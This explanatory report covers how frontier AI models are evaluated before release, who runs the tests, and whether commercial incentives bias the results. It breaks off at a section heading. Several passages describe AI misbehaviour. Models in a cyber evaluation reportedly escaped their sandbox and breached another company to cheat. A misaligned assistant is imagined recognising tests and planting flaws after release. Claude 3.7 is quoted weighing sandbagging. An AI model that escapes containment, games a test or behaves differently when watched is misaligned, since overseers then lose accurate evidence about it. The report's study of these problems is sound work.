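# The limits of AI evaluations: commercial incentives, competing tests, and whether results change what is released

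## How AI models are tested and how a release is decided

Companies that train large AI models, known as developers, test them before releasing them to the public. The tests cover what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Developers run most of these tests, and government institutes, hired contractors and non-profit research groups run the others. The developer then weighs the results, decides who may use the model and on what terms, and publishes the scores in a report called a system card.

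### Evaluations, benchmarks and audits

An evaluation is a structured test whose task, conditions and scoring are set before the model answers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares it to a standardised exam and keeps the word "assessment" for open-ended inquiry, which is closer to an essay exam.

A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Some benchmark makers keep part of the questions secret, as a "private holdout", so that developers can't train on them. Many evaluations are not benchmarks. For example, a panel of virologists might probe a single model for dangerous advice without a fixed list of questions.

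*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes tests, which generate evidence about what a model does, from audits, which check a claim somebody has already made, or the person making it. Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop nine in ten dangerous requests. Sending the model such requests is an evaluation. An auditor would ask whether the developer sent the right requests, used the version it sells, and reported every result. An audit therefore takes more time and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of audit. The lightest lasts a few weeks and relies mostly on querying the model as a customer would. The next lasts months and adds staff interviews, internal documents and some continuous monitoring.

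### The main methods

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers push it to do its best, and propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do without that push. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can look safe on one and dangerous on the other. An obedient model may help a criminal, and a disobedient one may be too weak to do much damage. Testers rely on five methods.

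- Question sets are the cheapest. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions, with images, on laboratory virology. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 0.58 for Mythos 5.1.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and leave it to work through many steps. On two long tasks about acquiring a dangerous virus, Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.
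- In red-teaming, people play the attacker. Specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4, with 4 standing for a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.
- Human uplift trials set the same task to people with the model and people without it. The gap in their success is the uplift.
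- Propensity tests place the model in a simulated situation, such as an office job, and count how often it lies, oversteps its permissions or claims to have finished work that it hasn't done.

Testers also attack a model's safeguards, meaning anything that limits the harm it can cause, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filters that catch misuse, and restrictions on who gets access.

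Developers choose the order of these methods largely by how much time and effort each takes. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the large developers' industry body, automated tests run quickly but often give only a partial picture, while red-teaming and uplift trials take longer and are more informative about the real world. So a developer can begin by comparing the new model with an older one it already considers safe. If the new model is no stronger, testing may end there. If it is stronger, the developer can check whether it removes a specific bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, and if no bottleneck remains, simulate a large part of the attack with and without the model.

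One difficulty throughout this process is elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability with tools, better prompts, extra training and repeated attempts. CSIS notes that scores vary considerably with prompts, tools, time and the user's skill. A low score can therefore reflect a weak model or too little effort by the testers.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. CSIS cites two biology studies that show why this matters. In one, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did multi-stage work in a laboratory, and models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed it. The first study tested whether people could write a protocol, not whether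 they could carry it out, so its result doesn't prove that novices can now make viruses.

### One model, from training to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes a release in enough detail to follow it step by step.

Training produces a series of saved versions, or snapshots. Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which answers many requests that the finished product would refuse. Anthropic chose which of these versions to test. Its staff ran the automated biology tests on several and reported the highest score. Red-teaming and uplift trials take longer, so staff ran those on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Comparing automated scores made them confident that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model.

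Anthropic first deployed the model internally, opening it to widespread use by staff on 24 February, six weeks before the system card appeared. Early signs in training had suggested that the model was very capable, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before such use. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. A separate Anthropic risk assessment describes heavy use of the model inside the company, for coding and generating data, while only certain customers had access.

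Most discussion of "release" concerns external deployment, to customers or the public, so internal deployment is easy to overlook. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks arise inside the company developing a model, often long before release. In one example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A check just before public release would have come too late to prevent this.

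To elicit Mythos Preview's best performance on the weapons tests, Anthropic next gave it search and research tools, let it reason at length, and rewrote the prompts after studying where it had failed. People with biology doctorates then used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, but none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Expert red-teamers found the model good at combining published research but weak when the work required a new approach.

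The staff then compared these findings with thresholds. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a safety framework, or a law, requires some action, and a safety framework is the developer's own published policy on what it tests for and how it will respond. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and can revise it. Three of its thresholds mattered most here:

| Threshold | What would cross it | Anthropic's judgement on Mythos Preview |
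|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Hard to be sure; strong safeguards applied |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Significant help towards damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Not crossed |
| Automated AI research | Two years of progress compressed into one | Not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model |

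These were judgement calls, as Anthropic acknowledges. The model had reached the top of the scale on many of the most objective tests, so the company had to rely on noisy trend lines and the impressions of its own staff.

The thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs. For Mythos Preview, these included classifiers (smaller programs that screen conversations in real time and block dangerous ones), controls on who could get an exemption, and security against theft of the model. The safeguards also need testing. Five months later, Anthropic tested those for Fable 5.1 with both internal and external attacks and found no evidence of a critical "jailbreak", a trick that defeats the protections.

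Anthropic also gave several external groups, including government organisations, pre-release access to Mythos Preview to test it for cyber, weapons, manipulation and loss-of-control risks, and used their results in its own assessment. The time allowed for such testing can be very short. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the turnaround that outside evaluators face as "razor-thin". Their findings inform the release decision, but the evaluators have no vote in it.

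Specialists wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on how the model's capabilities affected the company's overall risk assessment. The assessment concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but the company still decided against general release. In testing, Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. A footnote in the card adds that this decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Management therefore used its own discretion to withhold the model from the general market because of a test result, without any threshold requiring it to do so.

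The system card came out on the day of the announcement. Anthropic publishes one with each major release and separately issues risk reports that cover all its models at once.

Since then, the decision that tests have to inform has looked less like whether to release a model and more like which people get which version. In June, Anthropic released the model underlying its next Mythos to everyone as Fable 5, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, again describes one model in two forms: Fable for all users, and Mythos, with looser safeguards, for organisations that apply for access.

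Other developers set different thresholds. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

### First, second and third parties

First-party testing is done by the developer, second-party testing by a contractor the developer hires, and third-party testing by a body independent of the developer. The terms come from auditing, where they meant something slightly different. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) explains that a second-party audit was traditionally done by the other side of a contract, such as a public agency checking software it had bought, or by someone that side had hired. The paper also describes a disagreement over consultants whom a company pays to examine it. Some people would call them third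 parties, while others would not count their work as external because the company pays for it. The stricter usage is more helpful here because it takes into account who pays for the testing.

Developers do most AI testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. Government rules also favor self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some overlap. Self-assessment is practical because the developer has the model snapshots, the computers and the people who know the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the staff who build a model and the staff who assess it. But Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot identify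 every critical flaw in their systems, particularly once customers use them in settings that nobody anticipated during development.

Not every arrangement fits one of the three categories. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and took no payment, so it was not a contractor. But it tested an early snapshot of the model, using the access and information that Anthropic chose to provide. It recorded its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text. METR approved the final wording.

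### How release testing became standard

None of this was routine before 2023. METR proposed the idea of a published safety framework that year, and the first company piloted one in September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared twelve frameworks. All twelve committed the company to safeguards on deployment, and seven also committed it to eliciting a model's full abilities during testing. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for halting a deployment. By then, some of these practices were also part of California law and a European code of practice.

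Outside testing changed more slowly. Apollo Research recalls that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators and give them access like that of employees. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the step but warned that it might achieve little if the evaluators' findings did not influence decisions. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the partners credible and the work valuable, but thought the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

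Testing before release is now normal, and the developer still makes most of the choices about it while having a product to sell. The first question is therefore who designs the tests and whether commercial interest shapes the design. Results also conflict, as the three chemists' ratings did, and somebody has to decide which result counts. The last question is what happens after a bad result, given that Anthropic's own policy did not require its most striking decision of 2026.

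## Four views of what evaluations can be relied on for

People who build, run and study these tests disagree about how far to rely on the results. Developers and their industry body want companies to test their own models against thresholds the companies publish. Advocates of independent verification say nobody should judge a product they are selling. Researchers who study measurement doubt that today's tests are good enough to base a release decision on, whoever runs them. Some critics argue that even a good test can't justify a release, because it can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. Many organisations combine parts of these views. Anthropic, for example, runs most of its own tests but thinks outsiders should eventually judge the results.

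### Developers should test their own models

The main argument for self-testing is that the developer already has the snapshots and the people who know the model, and can begin before anyone outside knows the model exists. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on third-party assessments treats outside tests as a complement to this internal work, not a replacement. The Forum's member companies use outsiders to confirm that an internal test was sound, to check its conclusion by a different method, or to add expertise and staff that the company lacks. The developer chooses the purpose and timing. A targeted check of the company's own work may be enough if a model is far below a danger threshold, but a model close to a threshold may warrant independent tests as well.

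Outsiders would also struggle to repeat much of the work. According to the Forum, re-running a test properly may require a near-identical version of the model and a full record of the prompts and scoring rules. Some techniques depend on trade secrets or on infrastructure that a company can't safely share.

Developers can point to their skill as well as their access. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. Anthropic had built an automated attacker and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but the claim is specific and concerns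 a task at which a large crowd of outsiders ought to have the advantage.

Published thresholds address the worry that a company will decide what counts as dangerous only after seeing the result. Anthropic (2026) says its first framework, from 2023, pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and it activated those filters in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. The three companies now hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

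Supporters of self-testing can add that developers pay when a model does damage, and that a company with a high valuation has a lot to lose from a disaster. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control of their systems. It also reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November by selling shares to the public, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

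This is the weakest part of the case. A company can lose at most what it is worth, while the harms described in the safety frameworks, such as a pandemic worse than COVID-19, would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A high valuation is also a reason to launch on time. The arguments from access and skill are much stronger, but they show only that a developer can run the best test, not that it will report the result candidly or act on it. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's new risk reports add valuable transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

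Anthropic doesn't defend letting developers judge their own models as a permanent arrangement either. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Someone other than the seller should test

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, argues for independent testing even when developers are honest, because a company can only disclose what it knows. The technology is so new and is spreading so fast that developers alone cannot fully understand its risks. Outsiders are more numerous, with thousands willing to look for flaws, and more varied, so they notice problems that a company's staff, drawn from a narrow range of places and professions,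 would miss. They also have no commercial or contractual tie to the developer.

Bommasani and colleagues expect independent checks to change how companies compete. If every developer publishes its safety measures and a third party verifies them, customers and regulators will be able to tell which companies are careful and which are not. Verified compliance might also reduce a developer's legal liability.

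*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* is blunter and accuses companies of setting their own rules and grading "their own homework". It objects that the large developers mostly decide what testers assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the findings. The paper borrows the phrase "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" to describe what an outsider does when they see only what the developer chooses to show.

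The paper therefore wants licensed verification bodies, with rules that move those choices away from the developer:

- Before testing starts, the verifier files a plan that names the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence it needs. Neither side can then quietly change the question once results come in.
- If the company refuses to hand something over, it must propose an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator makes a binding decision.
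- The final report separates what passed, what failed and what the verifier couldn't assess. "Insufficient evidence" counts as a valid finding, so a company gains nothing by withholding information.
- A finding covers one version of a system in one setting. A new version, or a new use, needs a fresh review.

Other advocates favour embedded evaluators like those Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators assess a developer continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear route for raising an alarm.

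Support for some outside check is now broad. In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in current regulation. Microsoft, which sells AI itself, wants internal tests, assessment by qualified third parties, and government testing for the most serious risks. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes making the government tests a legal condition of release for the most advanced models.

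The argument from incentives gives readers good reason to discount a favourable result from a seller, though how much commercial interest skews developers' safety tests is an empirical question. But a tester with no motive to mislead may still lack skill, and will get wrong answers from a poor test. The claim about numbers has also become less secure, if Anthropic's automated attacker really does find more than hundreds of people do. Independent testers also have interests of their own. The paper on verification bodies was written by people who work for organisations that evaluate AI, and such organisations would gain business from the system it proposes.

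### Better measurement has to come first

Both camps assume that the tests work, but researchers who study measurement aren't convinced. A release decision depends on a chain of inferences, from a score to an ability, from the ability to what people could do with it, and from there to how much harm would follow. A test with good construct validity supports the first step. The later steps need separate evidence, which nobody has gathered for most tests.

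The Frontier Model Forum's guidance gives examples of how a test may fail to measure the ability it is meant to measure. Many cybersecurity tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. A high score might reflect a real ability to attack computers, or only an ability to solve puzzles. A quiz about dangerous pathogens might measure progress towards a weapon, or just a good knowledge of microbiology. The score itself may also be unreliable. When outsiders repeat a developer's test, they sometimes find programming errors, biased scoring, or that slightly rewording a question changes the result a lot.

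Some of these researchers think the field is testing the wrong object. The paper on verification bodies cites Weidinger and colleagues (2023), who found that most evaluations measure what text models can do and neglect how people interact with them and how they affect society. It also cites Kroll and colleagues (2026), who argue that safety arises from the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines around a model, so nobody can infer it from the model's performance alone. For example, the same model might sort job applications in one office and draft emails in another, and a single score can't describe the risk of both uses.

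Tests also favour tasks that are easy to mark. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use checkable tasks, and models have improved rapidly on them. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

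Having many tests makes this worse. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that, without shared technical standards, assessors design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare. If ten tests give conflicting results and nobody has agreed which matter most, the decision-maker can find support for almost any choice.

The most telling evidence for this position comes from a developer, Anthropic. It had expected its thresholds to be clear lines, but it reports that when models approached them, its staff couldn't tell whether they had crossed. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished.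 In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks developers for a strong written argument, and admits that companies may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

The proposed remedy is to build a science of evaluation before relying on evaluations. That would mean common standards, studies of whether scores predict real outcomes, and perhaps proficiency exams for evaluators, like the exams forensic laboratories use.

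All this is a good reason to distrust small differences between scores, but it offers less guidance on what to do while the science matures. Companies will keep releasing models, and ignoring the tests would leave release decisions to guesswork. A crude test can still detect a large jump from one model to the next, and when the evidence is ambiguous, a company can apply the stronger safeguards anyway, as Anthropic says it has done. The timing problem is harder to solve. If a careful study takes longer than the interval between models, measurement will never catch up unless studies get faster or releases become less frequent.

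### Tests can show danger but not safety

Better measurement wouldn't satisfy everyone. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the most systematic argument that evaluations can't justify a release. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI.

Tests put a lower bound on a model's ability, never an upper bound. When a model completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much. When it fails, the testers may not have drawn out its full ability, and no principled method exists for telling whether they have. If the best performance they obtain reaches the level at which a model becomes dangerous, the developer knows that it has a dangerous model. If that performance falls short, the model's full ability may or may not reach the dangerous level.

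Barnett and Thiergart illustrate the gap with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On one benchmark, it exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of programming error. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and instructions around it) without retraining it. It exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. A developer who had relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

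A model can also learn during use. It may have most of the skills that a dangerous task requires and learn the missing one from documents that a user supplies. Testing each skill separately would then make the model seem safer than it is.

Forecasting the next model is harder still. Safety frameworks commonly assume that milder warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does, leaving time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous ability might follow those signs before the next test, or that a single advance might produce both at once. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin that would hold while models scaled up sixfold, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of that kind. The company relied on rough estimates instead.

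Misuse by people is an important exception, because testers don't need to know everything a model could do. They only need to be better than the attackers at bringing out its abilities. Developers can give testers an advantage by providing helpful-only versions of the model and letting them retrain it for the dangerous task. But that advantage disappears if someone steals the model, and testers may still be no match for a well-funded state. The advantage also doesn't help with a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found.

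Barnett and Thiergart still support testing. They recommend audits by outsiders who have the same access as developers, limits set well below the level of real danger, layered security, and continuous monitoring for misbehaviour. In their view, a developer must act by the time a test gives a bad result, if not sooner, and should not treat a good result as permission to proceed.

The argument seems sound, but it also applies to many tests outside AI. No finite number of load tests proves that a bridge will never fall. Engineers certify bridges anyway, because they have a theory of materials that connects the tests to the untested cases. AI has no such theory yet, which is why Barnett and Thiergart confine their claim to the current paradigm, in which testers judge a model by its observed behaviour. The practical question is how large the gap between T and C is. If several skilled teams work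 hard on a model and stop finding improvements, that is decent evidence that the gap is small, though not proof. The gap may also be shrinking. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that later models might depend less on scaffolding, though they call this very uncertain.

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, think that testing does harm. A test only keeps a dangerous model off the market if a rule requires the company to act on the result. Where no such rule exists, they argue, testing absorbs money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for one. They also object that testing reverses the burden of proof. Leading scientists have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so the campaigners think a company should have to show that its research is safe before continuing. Under the present system, it may continue until somebody shows that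 a particular model is dangerous. They add that evaluators depend on companies for access, which may keep them quiet about extinction, and that the public may take this silence as reassurance.

Barnett and Thiergart's argument strengthens the point about the burden of proof. If tests can't establish safety, a company that had to prove safety couldn't do it with tests alone. But the objection is to testing that isn't backed by a rule. Drug regulators put the burden on the manufacturer, and they still need clinical trials. Lawmakers also find it easier to require a test that somebody already knows how to run. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It's hard to see how it could have done so if nobody had been developing the methods.

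### Alarming results without consequences

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Anton Leicht supports evaluations as a policy tool but is concerned about how repeated testing affects the people who read the results. When he wrote, OpenAI's o1 was still a recent model, and companies often published worrying findings about a model and released it anyway. He argues that each time this happens, ignoring such findings becomes more normal.

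According to Leicht, if the results show that current models are seriously dangerous, their release is a scandal, and evaluators should publicly demand that it stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, the release is acceptable, but the dramatic language around it is not, and that language will give people a reason to dismiss later warnings. Leicht holds the second view. He imagines opponents of regulation later pointing out that evaluators raised concerns about o1, that OpenAI released it anyway, and that nothing terrible followed. The comparison would be false, because a weak model's harmlessness is little evidence that a stronger model is safe, but it would be easy to make and hard to rebut.

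Two other features of the field make this more likely. First, many findings can be interpreted in opposite ways. If a model schemes in a test that encouraged it to scheme, worried readers see a dangerous ability, while sceptical readers see a model that did as it was told. Second, frightening results can serve as advertising, since a warning that a model could break into computers implies that it is very good with computers. A developer's bad news about its own product is therefore not necessarily sincere.

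Leicht proposes that each evaluation end with a recommendation, on a scale from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and a statement of whether the finding concerns this model or the general trend. Either the evaluators or some neutral body could make the recommendation. People could later check the recommendations to see who had raised a false alarm.

The mechanism is plausible, but Leicht does not measure it, and the record since then is less uniform than he feared. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale after seeing what it could do. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, puts the delay at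 six weeks. Neither case refutes Leicht, because he is worried about what people learn from the many releases that go ahead.

### Models that recognise a test

Anyone who relies on an evaluation assumes that the model will behave in use roughly as it did in the test. That assumption may fail if the model can tell testing from use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode, so inspectors measured the test emissions correctly but didn't learn what the cars emitted on the road. This example shows that the problem can arise in a machine without consciousness or desires.

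*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through a numerical example. A company has built a coding assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to plant security flaws in customers' software. The company runs 1,000 tests and will release the assistant only if it finds no planted flaws. Customers will then use the assistant 10,000 times.

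Suppose a misaligned assistant plants flaws at random in 1% of tasks. Its chance of getting through 1,000 tests without planting one is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. A clean record would be excellent evidence against misalignment, cutting the odds from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose that the assistant always knows when it is being tested. If it is misaligned, it behaves perfectly in all 1,000 tests and starts planting flaws after release. A well-behaved assistant would also pass every test, so the clean record is no evidence either way, and the probability of misalignment stays at 50% however many tests are run.

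Testing recovers much of its value if the assistant can't tell tests from real use. A misaligned assistant must then misbehave at the same rate in both, and the more often it misbehaves, the more it achieves but the more likely the company is to catch it. If the assistant gains nothing from behaving well after release, its best choice is to plant a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes it plants about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. Given that chance of passing, a clean record would only lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%. But the tests would also have limited the damage, because an assistant that misbehaved more often would probably have failed.

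In reality, a model might only sometimes find a clue about whether it is in a test or in real use. The value of extra tests then depends greatly on where the clues appear. If real use often contains an unmistakable sign, such as a payment that actually goes through, a misaligned model can behave well until it sees one, and extra tests will never catch it. If the clues appear in tests instead, the absence of a clue suggests real use. The model may then misbehave in a test it has failed to recognise, so more tests do help. Making tests more realistic therefore isn't always enough, because the model may still be able to recognise real use.

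A well-behaved model may also recognise a test, and doing so isn't misconduct. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce part of the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, during a biology test whose instructions stated that a high score would prevent its deployment. The model worked out that it was in a test, considered deliberately lowering its score by giving some wrong answers, which researchers call "sandbagging", and then submitted the correct ones.

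When a model recognises that it is being tested, propensity evaluations lose the most value as evidence, because they depend on the model behaving naturally. Capability evaluations remain partly reliable. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the ability whether or not it recognised the test, but a model that fails might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers can sometimes bring out a hidden ability with extra training. This works for known tasks, where people can supply examples of good performance, but not for skills that no human has.

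It is uncertain how much this affects current models, and developers don't claim to know. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Preparing society for failures

Kapoor and colleagues emphasise what happens outside the company. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour a broad set of defences, of which making models behave well is only one. They think the most neglected defence is societal resilience, the ability of institutions and the public to withstand harm and recover from it, and they want it to become central. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, was also a lead writer of the California report, so he evidently sees no conflict between resilience and independent testing.

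Their essay doesn't discuss release tests directly, but it implies that if a dangerous ability will soon be available from several developers, stopping one release gains only a little time. A test is then useful mostly for the warning it gives, as with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview to defenders.

Resilience also has limits. It suits small, repeated harms, such as fraud or ordinary computer intrusions, because people can learn from the early ones. It offers much less protection against a single irreversible catastrophe. Building it takes time, and deciding what to prepare for still requires some idea of what the models can do.

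### Where the views differ on the facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should have to prove what. Much of it, though, turns on matters that evidence could settle:

- Do developers report better safety results than independent testers get for the same model? If the difference is small, the Frontier Model Forum's position looks reasonable. If it is large, Bommasani and colleagues are right to want someone else to do the testing.
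- With enough time and access, do outsiders find serious problems that internal teams miss? Anthropic's comparison with its bug bounty bears on only one task, finding ways around its filters.
- Do test scores predict what people can actually do with a model? If they don't, it matters much less who runs the tests.
- How much more ability do users and attackers bring out after release than testers found before it? Barnett and Thiergart's argument has the most practical force where this gap is large.
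- How often do models recognise tests, and do they behave differently when they do?
- Have bad results changed what companies release, or do the releases go ahead regardless, as Leicht fears?
- How soon does a dangerous ability in one company's model become available elsewhere? The sooner it does, the less protection a single company gains the public by holding a model back, and the stronger the case for resilience.

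## Do commercial interests bias developers' own safety tests?

Commercial interests probably bias developers' own safety tests to some degree, but nobody has measured by how much. The clearest problem is how companies interpret their scores. In several cases, a developer published results that looked alarming and then called the model safe without explaining why. The scores have also often been too low, although careless testing lowers scores even when the testers have nothing to gain.

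Commercial interests can bias a developer's safety tests even if nobody lies. A safety test involves many choices with no single right answer, and staff facing a launch date can make a defensible choice each time and still end up with overly favorable results.

### Choices that can favour a release

A company has to decide which dangers to look for. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed what the large developers had published. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks, and Amazon said it had done a little red-teaming, but neither shared the results. Companies outside the five largest Western developers had apparently run no tests for dangerous capabilities.

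Testers also choose which version of the model to examine. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic cautiously ran the automated biology tests on several snapshots and reported the highest score. Samadi (2026) notes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1 and warned that the released version might perform differently. A developer that tests every snapshot and releases the first one that passes could also release a flawed model by chance. Suppose a badly flawed snapshot has a 10% chance of passing a set of behaviour tests by luck. If the developer tests seven such snapshots and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. The developer could then publish a clean result for a flawed model without misreporting any number in the system card.

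Developers also sometimes test under severe time pressure, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. A rushed team finds less, and once a team has a reassuring result, it has little reason to keep testing in the time left.

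The most influential choice may be what counts as a dangerous result. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the limit of what most of its tests for autonomous work could measure. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

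METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely". Staff read at the start of the survey that the company would use it to rule a danger level in or out, and the key table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

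Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim. METR had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. Still, checking only the worrying answers skews a survey even if every conversation is fair. If two people overstate the risk because they misread the question, and two others understate it for the same reason, the follow-up corrects only the overstatements.

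Developers then decide what to publish. Reed and colleagues compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a 23-item checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, yet seven items appeared in none of them. No company fully described how it had elicited the model's abilities, and none stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. Without this, readers can't tell whether any score would have stopped the release.

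### How many attempts to allow

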